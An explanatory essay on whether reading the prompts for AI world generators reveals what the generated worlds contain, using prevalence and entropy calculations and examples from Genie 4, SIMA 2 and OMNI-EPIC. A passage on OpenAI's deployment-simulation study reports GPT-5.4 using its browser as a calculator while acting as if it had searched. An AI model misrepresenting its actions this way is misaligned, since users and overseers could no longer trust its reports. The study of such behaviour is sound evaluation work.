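# Whether auditing prompts is enough to know what a promptable world generator produces

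## How a written prompt becomes an interactive world

A promptable world generator is an AI model that produces an interactive environment from a text or image prompt. A user types a description, such as "a snowy street at dusk," and the model shows that street as moving video. When the user presses a key to walk forward, the model generates what comes into view next, usually frame by frame. Nobody built the street beforehand, and no file lists its houses. Many researchers call these systems world models, though that term also covers any model that predicts how an environment responds to actions.

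People explore generated worlds for fun, and AI agents can act in them too. An agent here is a model that takes in what is on the screen and chooses which key to press or where to point the mouse. Language models can simulate environments in text, writing the replies of a shop, computer terminal or customer. A developer who trains an agent in generated worlds may produce thousands of them. Anyone can read the file of prompts, but almost nobody will watch the large amount of video generated from it. Whether reading the prompts is enough to know what the video contains depends on how the generator turns a prompt into video.

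### The generation loop

The generator starts from the prompt and produces an opening image or a short burst of video. After that it works in a loop. At each step it takes in the prompt, the most recent frames and the latest action, and from these it computes a probability distribution over what the next few frames might look like. It draws one possibility from that distribution, displays it and adds it to the stock of recent frames. Then the next action arrives and the loop goes round again. Write x for the prompt, fₜ for the chunk of frames at step t, aₜ for the action at that step, and k for the number of earlier chunks that the model can take into account. Then each step is

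fₜ ~ P(fₜ | x, fₜ₋ₖ, …, fₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where the sign ~ stands for a random draw. The action can be a key press or a camera movement. In the newest systems it can also be a typed command, such as a request for rain.

An episode is one continuous run of interaction in a generated world, from the opening frame until the run stops. A seed is the number that fixes the generator's random choices. With the same prompt and the same actions but a new seed, a generated street will have different shopfronts and perhaps different people.

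The prompt appears in the formula at every step, so in one sense it always matters, but the other inputs change. At the first step there are no earlier frames, so the model has only the prompt and the seed to work from. A minute later, at 24 frames a second, it has produced 1,440 frames. The recent ones can contain many details that were not in the prompt, such as a parked van, a man at a bus stop, or the side road that the user has just turned into. The next frames have to fit those details as well as the prompt.

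Oasis, an older and cruder system that the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, shows how much a generated world can depend on its recent frames. It imitates the block-building game Minecraft, starting from a picture rather than a written prompt and generating each frame from the one before. Willison (2024) noticed that a player who looks straight up at the sky, or straight down at the ground, comes back to a brand new world. This is probably because a frame full of sky holds no information about the hill the player was standing on, so the model cannot rebuild it. Decart and Etched also published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of a smaller version of Oasis, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, choose the seed and repeat a run exactly. Users of a company's hosted service usually cannot do this.

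The loop also means that a generated world is never finished. The model does not generate what lies around a corner until an agent turns it, and two agents that start from the same prompt and seed but walk in opposite directions will end up with different worlds. So even an inspector with unlimited time could examine only individual episodes, because the prompt does not produce a single, complete world.

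### Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2

Genie 4 is Google DeepMind's current generator. Google announced it for trusted testers on 28 October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*) and opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The model takes text and images as input. During a run, a user can type further instructions to change the weather, move the camera or bring in a new character, and the model generates matching sound, including speech.

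Google DeepMind's official page for Genie 4 gives the length of an episode as "a few minutes of continuous interaction". Gangwar reports that the model can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, Genie 3. DeepMind acknowledges that details can shift as a run goes on. It uses Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, to interpret prompts and plan events behind the scenes.

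The example prompts on that page vary widely in how much they specify. One uses fourteen words to set a scene in which a show at the Royal Opera House has just finished and the character is a member of the audience. Another takes more than two hundred words to describe a landscape made entirely of stained glass, including the sky and the water. A third asks for a river with exactly two axolotls (a kind of salamander), adds "no more", and ends by telling the model not to mix species or add legs, probably because the writer had seen extra legs in earlier output.

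Runway, a company that makes video-generation models, released a research preview of a comparable system in September 2026. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) is unusually explicit about the system's input, which the company splits into a part that persists and a part that changes with time.

The persistent part is a written description and a first frame. The description covers the scene, the "subjects" who can take part in events, and the "laws", conventions such as how gravity behaves or whom the camera follows. In Runway's worked example, the scene is a wet pavement with brick buildings and yellow leaves, and the subjects are a street sweeper in an orange vest and a woman in a green trench coat. The law is that gravity works as on Earth and the camera follows the woman.

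The part that changes is a stream of events. Each event is a piece of free text with a start and end time, and it applies to one subject or to the whole scene. For example, a sweeper sweeps leaves, a woman asks for directions, or a dust storm rolls in. Events can overlap. Camera movement is a separate input, given frame by frame. The output is 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound.

To build its world generator, Runway says it first trained its existing audio and video model on this input format. That model was bidirectional, meaning it worked on all the frames of a clip together, so early frames could depend on later ones. It couldn't respond to a player, because the later frames depend on moves the player hasn't made yet. Runway therefore trained it further into an autoregressive model, which generates frames in order and uses only what has already happened. This also removed the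 fixed length. Runway says its sessions have no preset end, while Genie 4's last minutes.

In both systems, part of the prompt may be a picture, and more text may arrive halfway through an episode and add a new person to the scene. An auditor who reads only the opening descriptions therefore misses some of the instructions.

### Agents in generated worlds

The idea of training agents in generated worlds is older than the current systems. Google DeepMind (2024) suggested when it introduced Genie 2 that future agents could train in a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds", and it again lists agents that learn new skills as an application on its page for Genie 4. Such a pipeline has roughly the following steps.

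1. A person or a language model writes a set of world prompts.
2. The generator renders a world from each prompt, with one seed or several.
3. A person or a model gives the agent a task in that world, such as finding a red door.
4. The agent acts and the generator renders the results, until the episode ends.
5. A person or a model scores the recording.
6. The developer trains the agent on the scored attempts, or treats the scores as a test result.

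The world prompt and the task are separate texts here, and the generator doesn't need to receive the task. The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that the simulation has no information about the agent's goals and responds only to the agent's actions. If the task is to find a lollipop and the prompt describes a sweet shop without naming any sweets, the task is possible only if the generator happens to put a lollipop in the shop.

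Google DeepMind has described one pipeline in some detail. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that plays video games and follows instructions in them. The team built it on a small Gemini model and trained it in seven commercial games and three research simulations. The agent receives the same pictures a player would, at 720p, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It gets no hidden information about the state of the game. Most of its training data came from people playing.

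The team then put the agent into photorealistic city and natural worlds that they had made with Genie 3. Nothing in its training had looked like these worlds, but it could still find its way to particular points of interest. The team presented this as a demonstration, with examples but no success rate.

The agent then learned from its own attempts, which is the step that matters most for auditing. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from where the agent was, and it could shift them towards skills that needed work. A second Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team had tuned the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. They then trained the agent on the scored attempts and repeated the cycle.

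They first showed the full cycle in ASKA, a Viking survival game they had kept out of the earlier training. On a fixed list of tasks, the agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter, but by the end it was above the success threshold on all of them.

The team divided their Genie 3 worlds into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing, with tasks that mostly involved navigation. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. After self-training, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones, in which it had not trained. So the agent learned something in generated worlds that carried over to other generated worlds. The evidence is modest because the same Gemini-based scorer supplied both the training signal and the reported scores, but the pipeline works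 at least a little.

The SIMA Team do not report who or what wrote the prompts for the Genie 3 worlds their agent practised in, how many worlds there were, or whether anyone checked the worlds against the prompts. The source of the tasks is also not fully clear. The paper shows Gemini setting tasks in ASKA, but for Genie 3 it mentions only that Gemini scored the attempts. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes a cycle that begins with Gemini providing a task and an estimated reward, and adds that the team also used self-improvement in Genie worlds. These gaps are not serious faults in what the team call a first preliminary example, but the only details an outsider has about what the agent practised on are the words "urban" and "natural", a lollipop and a mushroom.

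Gemini processed the video of every attempt it scored, but its instructions were to score the agent's performance, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A street could have been empty in every episode, or full of accidents, and the scores would not have reflected this unless it got in the agent's way.

### What a prompt audit is, and why it appeals

An ordinary simulator has an internal state that can be inspected separately from the images it renders. In their research environments, the SIMA Team could test some tasks by reading that state, for instance to check whether a cube had left the floor. Commercial games rarely expose their state, so for those the team used software that recognises text on the screen. Frame-by-frame generators are even harder to inspect. They typically keep no list of objects to query, because the world consists of the frames.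 The prompt is the closest thing they have to a game's level file.

In a prompt audit, people or software inspect the set of prompts without looking at the worlds rendered from them. An auditor might count how many prompts mention a kitchen, search for forbidden subjects, look for near-duplicates, or ask a language model to sort the prompts by setting, weather and time of day.

Auditing prompts is attractive largely because it takes less time than watching the worlds. Watching one two-minute episode from each of 10,000 worlds takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks for one person, and covers only one seed and one route through each world. If each prompt is 100 words long, the prompts total a million words, which a person could read in about 70 hours and software can search in seconds. Prompts are also easy to share with an outsider who has no access to the generator, and two auditors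 who disagree about a prompt can at least point to the same sentence.

Because the prompts are written first, a developer who audits them can also remove a bad one, or add a hundred where coverage looks thin, before paying to render any frames.

Auditing prompts is well worth doing if they reveal what the worlds contain, but how much they reveal depends on what one wants to know. One of Google DeepMind's example prompts for Genie 4 describes a rural Japanese railway station in the 1980s, with a deep-red local train on the nearest track, an inspector in a navy uniform close to the camera, and passengers with luggage crowding the platform. If the generator mostly follows its instructions, someone who reads this prompt can be fairly confident that the world will contain a red train. The prompt neither asks for nor rules out a small child alone at the platform edge. Station crowds sometimes include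 children, and sometimes a child has wandered off, so a model that has learned what stations look like may well occasionally generate an unaccompanied child.

Omissions from a prompt can sometimes help predict what the world will contain. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 often produces clear, legible writing only when the description includes it. If that holds, a prompt that doesn't specify the words on a station sign is decent evidence that the sign will be illegible. But a prompt that doesn't mention children is very weak evidence that none will appear.

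Useful questions are about a specific property, such as how often an unattended child appears. A developer of delivery robots might ask this to find out whether an agent has had any practice being careful around unattended children, or to check that a safety test included the case. The answer is a prevalence, the share of rendered worlds that have the property. A prompt audit gives only the share of prompts that mention it.

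An invented example shows how much the share of prompts that call for something can differ from the share of worlds that contain it. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 prompts (0.5%) call for a child alone, and the generator obeys 80% of them. Suppose it also puts a lone child, unasked, into 2% of the other 9,950 worlds. A lone child then appears in 40 worlds where the prompt called for one and 199 where it did not. That is about 2.4% of all worlds, nearly five times the share the auditor counted in the prompts. The 80% and 2% rates are properties of the generator, so the auditor cannot learn them by reading the prompts.

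## When the distribution of prompts determines the distribution of worlds

The lone-child example depended on two numbers describing the generator, the 80% and the 2%. A little algebra shows how much depends on numbers like these, and when an auditor can do without them.

### From prompts to prevalence

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and renders one world from each. The probability of picking a particular prompt x at random, written p(x), is then 1 in 10,000. If the developer renders some prompts more often, those prompts have a larger p(x).

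A generated world is never finished, so let w stand for the recording of one episode. Write p(w|x) for the chance that the generator produces the recording w when it starts from x. The randomness comes partly from the seed and partly from what the agent does, so assume for now that the same unchanging agent acts in every world. The distribution of worlds is then

p(w) = Σₓ p(x) p(w|x)

The probability of a recording is the sum, over all prompts, of the probability of the prompt times the probability that the prompt leads to that recording.

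Nobody cares how likely one exact recording is, so it helps to ask about a property instead, such as an open flame somewhere in the episode. Let q(x) be the chance that an episode rendered from prompt x has the property. Then

prevalence = Σₓ p(x) q(x)

which is the average of q over the prompts. The lone-child figure comes out of this formula as 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.02, or about 2.4%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity for language models. It defines the "elicitation probability" of a query as the chance that a sampled answer shows some specified behaviour, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas. This can be estimated as the fraction of many answers to the same query that show the behaviour. The paper finds that many queries have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, so even a query that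 the model almost always refuses can sometimes get a useful answer after enough attempts.

A prompt audit gives p(x) exactly, because the auditor has the whole list of prompts, but it does not give q(x), which is a property of the generator.

### Two generators and one audit report

Suppose no prompt in a set mentions fire. Half the prompts describe kitchens, 30% workshops and 20% yards. Two generators, A and B, differ in how often they add an open flame.

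| Setting in the prompt | Share of prompts | Worlds with a flame, generator A | Worlds with a flame, generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| Workshop | 30% | 1% | 5% |
| Yard | 20% | 0.5% | 1% |
| All prompts | 100% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

The bottom row applies the prevalence formula, which gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.4% for generator A and 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.7% for generator B. Over 100,000 episodes, the agent meets about 1,400 worlds with a flame in A and about 6,700 in B. The audit report is identical for both generators because half of the prompts in each are for kitchens and none mention fire.

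The prompts still have some influence. If the developer replaces the kitchens with workshops and yards, in the same proportions as before, the prevalence of flames falls to 0.8% in A and 3.4% in B. But flames are still more than twice as common in B without kitchens as in A with kitchens in half of its prompts, and the auditor can't tell from the prompts which of the two the developer is using.

Even small values of q matter when there are many episodes. The chance that at least one of n episodes has the property is

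1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ))

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing some hazard, a person who watches a hundred worlds will probably never see it, while a training run of 100,000 episodes will contain about ten cases.

Prevalence also leaves out how q varies across the prompts. Two generators could both produce flames in 1% of worlds, one with a 1% chance for every prompt and the other every time for 100 of the 10,000 prompts and never for the rest. Finding and deleting those 100 prompts would remove the flames from the second generator's worlds, but deleting prompts wouldn't lower the rate for the first. Jones and colleagues found that the risk from language models is often concentrated in the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which makes it easier to fix a problem by editing the input.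 Unprompted details such as a lit stove are probably spread across more prompts, since any kitchen can have one.

### When reading the prompts is enough

An auditor can estimate a property's prevalence from the prompts alone if q(x) is close to 0 or 1 for every prompt and a reader can tell which. For the Japanese station prompt, q for "contains a red train" is presumably close to 1. For a prompt that describes the inside of a submarine, q for "contains a giraffe" is close to 0. When both conditions hold, the auditor can count the prompts with q(x) close to 1, because their share is nearly the same as the share of worlds that have the property.

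Even when q is extreme, a reader of the prompts may not be able to tell what it is. Suppose a generator puts a smoking barbecue in every yard it renders because so many yards in its training videos had one. Then q is exactly 1 for yards, but no one would guess that from reading the prompts.

Otherwise the auditor needs estimates of q that come from somewhere other than the prompts, usually from worlds that somebody has already rendered and watched. Call the estimate q̂(x), and suppose it is within e of the truth for every prompt. The estimated prevalence is then within e as well:

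|Σₓ p(x) q̂(x) − Σₓ p(x) q(x)| ≤ Σₓ p(x) |q̂(x) − q(x)| ≤ e

The error in the average is at most the average size of the errors for individual prompts, and it is often smaller because overestimates for some prompts offset underestimates for others. But errors about unprompted detail are unlikely to cancel this way, because an auditor who sees no mention of fire and so sets q to zero underestimates it for every prompt.

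An e of one percentage point is excellent for checking whether about 60% of the worlds contain people. It is poor for the flames in generator A, because with an estimate of 1.4% the true prevalence could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.4%, a sixfold range. For rare properties, it is better to limit the ratio between the estimate and the true value. If every q̂(x) is within a factor of two of the true q(x), the estimated prevalence is also within a factor of two of the true prevalence, however small that is. Someone guessing from text would find it hard to be that accurate.

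### How much of the variety comes from the prompts

Developers often want variety as much as they want any particular property. A prompt audit can show that 10,000 prompts are all different, and it is tempting to conclude that the worlds differ just as much. Entropy, a measure of variety in bits, helps to state what does and doesn't follow. The entropy of a choice is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out which option came up:

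H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely prompts have an entropy of 2 bits, since two questions are enough to identify one of them. The entropy of the worlds splits into two parts:

H(W) = I(W;X) + H(W|X)

H(W|X) is the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed, such as the different kitchens that one kitchen prompt produces with different seeds. The mutual information, I(W;X), is the variety due to differences among prompts. It also equals H(X) − H(X|W), where H(X|W) is how unsure a viewer still is about which prompt produced a world after watching it.

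Two useful fractions have the mutual information as their numerator. The **prompt share**, I(W;X)/H(W), is the fraction of the variety among worlds that is due to differences among prompts. The **transmission score**, I(W;X)/H(X), is the fraction of the variety among prompts that carries over to the worlds. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) introduced the transmission score for language models that write stories, poems and arguments. A model writes several short outlines and then one text from each, and the score measures how much of the variety among the outlines carries over to the texts. In the paper's tests, about half did.

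The two fractions can differ even in tiny cases. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts, for a home kitchen, a canteen kitchen, a workshop and a garage.

| What the generator does | H(X) | H(W) | I(W;X) | Prompt share | Transmission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renders each prompt in four equally likely versions | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 50% | 100% |
| Renders each prompt in one fixed way | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
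| Renders both kitchens as one world, and the workshop and garage as another | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores the prompt and picks one of four worlds at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0% | 0% |

When the generator adds 2 bits of detail, the worlds keep all the variety in the prompts, but that is only half of their total variety. When the generator has one fixed default for each prompt, the prompt fully determines the world, so a prompt for a home kitchen always gives the agent the same one. When the four prompts collapse into two worlds, the prompt still fully determines the world, but half of the variety that the auditor counted is lost.

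So a high prompt share isn't always good. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the conditional entropy of models' outputs with that of their training data. Conditional entropy, H(W|X), is the variability that the input doesn't explain. They found that it was lower for language models than for their training data, and they saw a similar gap in image generators that work from a class label or a caption. World generators may not behave the same way, but if they do, one kitchen prompt gives a narrower range of kitchens than real life does. That lack of variety would raise the prompt share and make the prompts more informative.

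A prompt share of 100% means that someone who had already seen the world for each prompt could name it from the prompt alone. An auditor who has read only the prompts may still not know what the worlds contain. For example, if the fixed default for "home kitchen" has a pan on a lit stove, the auditor can't learn that from those two words.

The entropy of the prompts also limits how much they can account for. A set of 10,000 equally likely prompts has an entropy of about 13.3 bits, so I(W;X) can't be more than 13.3 bits. Suppose 30 independent yes-or-no details describe each generated street, such as whether a van is parked there, and yes and no are equally likely for each. The streets then have 30 bits of entropy, and the prompts account for at most about 44% of it, however well the generator follows them.

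That calculation also shows that both fractions depend on how the worlds are described, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation of their score. The prompt share will probably be near 100% if each world is described only by its type of room, but it will be close to zero if each is described pixel by pixel. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) similarly splits variety into a factor that the prompts explain and a factor that the model adds, using the similarity between outputs.

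Suppose the description is only whether the world contains a flame, and the prompt is only the type of setting. Based on the earlier table, the prompt share is then about 2% for generator A and 5% for generator B, so knowing that a world is a kitchen helps very little in predicting whether it has a flame. The table is still enough to calculate that 6.7% of B's worlds have one. When the prompt share is low, it is hard to tell which worlds have a property, but we can still calculate what fraction do if q is known.

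### What an unchanged generator guarantees

The best argument for prompt audits starts from a developer who has rendered a large first batch of worlds, inspected it carefully and been satisfied. A language model then writes a second batch of prompts, and the developer must decide whether someone has to watch the worlds generated from them too.

The answer depends on how different the two sets of prompts are. A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a list of categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the first set was 50% kitchens, 30% workshops and 20% yards, and the second is 60% kitchens, 30% workshops and 10% yards, the distance is 10 percentage points.

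A theorem called the data processing inequality says that if two distributions go through the same random process, the distance between them can't grow. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) gives it in a general form, for total variation and a whole family of similar distances, and for any Markov kernel. A Markov kernel is a rule that turns each input into a random output with fixed probabilities. A generator with fixed weights and settings, together with an agent that doesn't change, is a rule of this kind. So if P and P′ are the old and new distributions of prompts, and W and W′ are the distributions of worlds that result,

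TV(W, W′) ≤ TV(P, P′)

This is easy to see for a single property, whose prevalence changes by Σₓ (p′(x) − p(x)) q(x). If the distance between the prompt distributions is d, the prompts that became more common gained d in total probability and the others lost d. Prevalence rises the most, by exactly d, when q is 1 for every prompt that gained probability and 0 for every prompt that lost it. If q varies less, the change is at most d times the gap between the largest and smallest q.

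In the example with 10 points more kitchens and 10 points fewer yards, the prevalence of any property can change by at most 10 points. The prevalence of flames rises by 0.15 points in generator A, from 1.4% to 1.55%, and by 0.9 points in generator B, from 6.7% to 7.6%.

This result covers every property of the worlds at once, including those nobody thought to check. The auditor doesn't need to understand the generator or have access to it. The result also holds when there are other fixed steps between prompt and world, such as a language model that rewrites the prompts, because a chain of fixed random steps is itself a fixed random step. A developer who has examined the worlds carefully once can then check later batches by reading the prompts, and a small difference between the distributions of prompts means a small difference between the distributions of worlds.

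The guarantee is weaker, however, for rare properties. Suppose an unattended child appeared in 0.1% of the first batch of worlds, and the new prompts are 2 percentage points away from the old ones. Under the inequality, the prevalence could reach 2.1%, 21 times higher. This could happen if the 2% of prompts that differ all describe school gates.

A more awkward problem is how to measure the distance between two sets of prompts. Two batches of 10,000 freshly written prompts may have no text in common. Compared as exact texts, they are then at the maximum distance of 1, and the inequality is uninformative. It makes more sense to compare the processes that wrote the prompts, but the auditor sees only samples from each. So auditors sort the prompts into categories and compare the counts, as in the example above.

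Sorting prompts into categories is itself a fixed process, so the data processing inequality applies to it as well. The distance between the category counts can't be larger than the distance between the full prompt distributions, and it may be much smaller. For example, both batches might have exactly 50% kitchens, but the first has tidy family kitchens and the second has restaurant kitchens during the dinner rush. The category counts would be the same, even though flames might well appear several times as often in the second batch's worlds. To rely on the counts, an auditor has to assume that the prompts within each category haven't changed in any way that affects the generator's output.

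A sharper version of the inequality uses the Dobrushin coefficient, the largest total variation distance between the output distributions of any two inputs. If the coefficient is 0.3, a shift of 10 points in the distribution of prompts can shift the distribution of worlds by at most 3. *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) uses the coefficient to measure how much usefulness for statistics is lost when noise is added to protect people's data. When the coefficient is close to zero, the output is essentially the same for every input distribution, so the data are private but useless for statistics. A world generator with a coefficient near zero would give the auditor an excellent guarantee, but only because its worlds hardly depended on the prompts. If a generator follows its prompts at all well, anybody can tell the worlds it makes from a kitchen prompt and a yard prompt apart,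 so the coefficient is close to 1 and the sharper version is barely stronger than the original inequality.

### When the generator or the agent changes

The inequality compares two sets of prompts that go through the same process. If the process changes too, the change in prevalence has two parts:

new − old = Σₓ (p′(x) − p(x)) q(x) + Σₓ p′(x) (q′(x) − q(x))

Here q′ is the chance of the property after the change. The inequality limits the first sum, which comes from the prompts. The second sum comes from the generator and the agent, and is limited only by the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

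Suppose a developer who is worried about fire cuts kitchens from 50% of the prompts to 30%, and raises workshops to 40% and yards to 30%. In the same week, the developer switches from generator A to generator B. An auditor who compares the two sets of prompts reports fewer kitchens and probably expects fewer flames. That would have been right with generator A, where the prevalence of flames would have dropped from 1.4% to 1.15%, but with generator B it is 5.3%. The new generator added 4.15 points, while the new prompts removed only 0.25.

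The best evidence on how much a change of model matters comes from language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had a new model reply instead. They measured how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these rates with the rates after release. For 11 of the 20 kinds, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the previous model and GPT-5.4.

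Users also changed what they asked between the two releases, so the new model isn't responsible for all of that. The researchers estimated the effect of the prompts by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from the earlier model's period and on conversations from its own. Changes in the conversations never moved a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers' largest forecasting errors came from differences between their test setup and the live service. They had forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the real figure was 35.2. They attributed most of that gap to the setup.

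For world generators, the "unchanged generator" in the inequality therefore has to include everything between the prompt and the frames. A different sampling method, a cheaper way of serving the model or a new safety filter can change q even if the model's name stays the same.

The calculator trick had first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that replaying old conversations with a new model can bring out behaviours absent from the originals. An auditor who read only the users' messages would have had no reason to expect the trick, since the users had presumably asked ordinary questions.

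Google DeepMind says Genie 4 uses Gemini models to interpret prompts and plan events, and another model, Gemini Omni, to anchor the simulations in real-world appearance and behaviour. An update to any of these models could change what a given prompt produces, and the developer sending the prompts may not know about it.

The agent is the other part of the process that can change. Its actions feed into every step of the generation loop, so q(x) is the chance that prompt x produces the property when a particular agent is acting. A change in the agent's goals affects the world only through its actions.

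Generator A's 2% chance of a flame in a kitchen could arise if the agent reached the stove in a quarter of kitchen episodes and the stove was lit in 8% of those. If the agent then learned to explore better and reached the stove in three quarters of kitchen episodes, with the same prompts and the same generator, the chance of a flame in a kitchen would rise to 6% and the overall prevalence would rise from 1.4% to 3.4%.

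One could try to repair the inequality by counting the agent's actions as part of the input, but small differences in behaviour add up quickly. Suppose two versions of an agent make one choice a second and, given the same recent history, choose differently 1% of the time. Over a two-minute episode, the chance that they choose differently at least once is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The two distributions of worlds can therefore differ by at most about 70 percentage points, a limit too weak to offer much reassurance. The actual difference may be far smaller, since many of the differing choices will lead to similar worlds, but finding out requires examining rendered worlds.

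This is a minor problem for a fixed test of a finished agent. It matters more in training, which is meant to change how the agent behaves. An estimate of q from the first week of training describes what an unskilled agent ran into, but by the last week the agent may be opening doors it used to walk past.

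## The prompts that are audited and the text the generator receives

The calculations above assumed a finished list of prompts that the generator receives as written. In practice, people usually write the list with a language model, and other software often changes the prompts before the generator receives them. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so a list of 10,000 prompts may contain far fewer than 10,000 ideas. An auditor who reads the list may also be reading text that the generator never received.

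### Writing thousands of prompts

The simplest way to get varied text from a language model is to send it the same request many times, but this works badly because the model often repeats its answers. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google language model, 1,000 times to state a random colour, and got 33 different colours. When they instead told it to write a numbered list of 100 colours and print the one at a given position, chosen at random for each run, they got 383 different colours in 1,000 runs. Adding a second list, of 100 variants of the chosen colour, raised this to 782.

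The longer instructions help partly because an ordinary random-number generator makes some of the choices, and partly because the model can't fill a list of 100 with the few colours it produces most readily. Chen and colleagues used instructions like these to produce about 11 million questions for training chatbots. For the academic questions, they drew a topic from a list Gemini had already written, had the model name 40 subtopics, and picked one by number.

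A developer can produce world prompts in the same way, starting from seed lists of settings, times of day, kinds of weather and groups of people. Lists of 50 settings, 6 times of day, 8 kinds of weather and 10 groups of people give 24,000 combinations. A program draws one combination and a language model turns it into a paragraph. If the developer keeps a table of what went into each prompt, an auditor can easily count from it.

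If the program draws each attribute independently, a school gate at three in the morning is as common as a school gate at three in the afternoon. The table also records only what the developer asked the language model to write about, so the auditor has to read the paragraph to find out whether the model left out the fog or added a dog.

Another way to get variety is to keep an archive of earlier prompts, show some of them to the model, and ask for something new.

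### OMNI-EPIC, where the world is a program

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, which runs in a loop and invents tasks for a simulated robot. The system predates the current world generators and uses PyBullet, a conventional physics simulator, but it is a good example because every stage can be inspected.

1. The archive starts with three task descriptions, one of which is to cross a bridge with gaps.
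2. A program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including some that the robot failed to learn.
3. A language model reads these and writes a description of a new task, which should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
4. A language model turns the description into Python code for the simulator. The code also contains the reward and a check for success. If it doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
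5. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
6. The robot trains on the task, and the task joins the archive as a success or, after several attempts, a failure.

The system uses embeddings to find similar tasks. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Faldor and colleagues computed each task's embedding from its description and code together.

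Over long runs without any robot training, the full system spread its tasks over significantly more of the embedding space than versions without the archive or without the interest check. In one shorter run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the interest check rejected one.

Step 4 sets this system apart from Genie 4, because someone who wants to know what a world contains can read its code. The code can include things the description leaves out. According to the description of task 12 in the same run, the robot must travel between two platforms across 30 metres of terrain filled with rocks and 3-metre-tall trees. The code also puts a one-metre-high wall along each side of the terrain. The walls are probably there because Faldor and colleagues had told the language model that the robot must not be able to go around obstacles.

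We can also calculate probabilities from the code without rendering anything. It places ten obstacles and makes each a rock or a tree with equal chance, so the chance that a world has no tree is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In the notation of the previous section, q(x) for "contains a tree" is 99.9%. The code also mistakenly centres each tree half a metre above the ground, which buries one metre of a 3-metre tree. The code for task 13, an easier version that the system wrote after the robot failed, puts the trees at the right height.

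In another description in the run, the robot starts facing a tower of blocks. The task's own code moves the tower to a random spot on a platform 50 metres wide but does not turn the robot towards it. An auditor who read only the descriptions would be wrong about the walls, the trees and the tower.

Reading the code answers most questions about what is in the world, but not all of them. Fifty people watched videos of the robot's attempts, and their judgement of whether it had succeeded agreed with the programmed check 72.7% of the time. In a learned generator, the weights do the job of this code, and nobody can read through billions of them to find what produces a wall.

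### How much language models repeat themselves

OMNI-EPIC has an archive because language models otherwise keep returning to the same few ideas. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured this in *NOVELTYBENCH* with 1,100 prompts that should get varied answers from people. They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models and counted how many were different enough that someone who had read one would gain from reading another. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.74, although its answers were often poor. Larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

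One of the 100 prompts asks for a name for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Five of GPT-4o's answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight researchers who answered it suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

In the same study, neither rephrasing the question nor adding a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer increased variety much. Leaving the model's earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one was much more effective. All three models tested this way roughly matched the variety of the eight people, who all belonged to one institution and so were probably less varied than the public. This supports the archive method, though the model can't read all 10,000 prompts each time and sees only a selection.

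In a larger study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions from real users, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. They report detailed results for 25 models. For each set of 50 answers, they computed embeddings and averaged the similarity over all pairs. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the sets.

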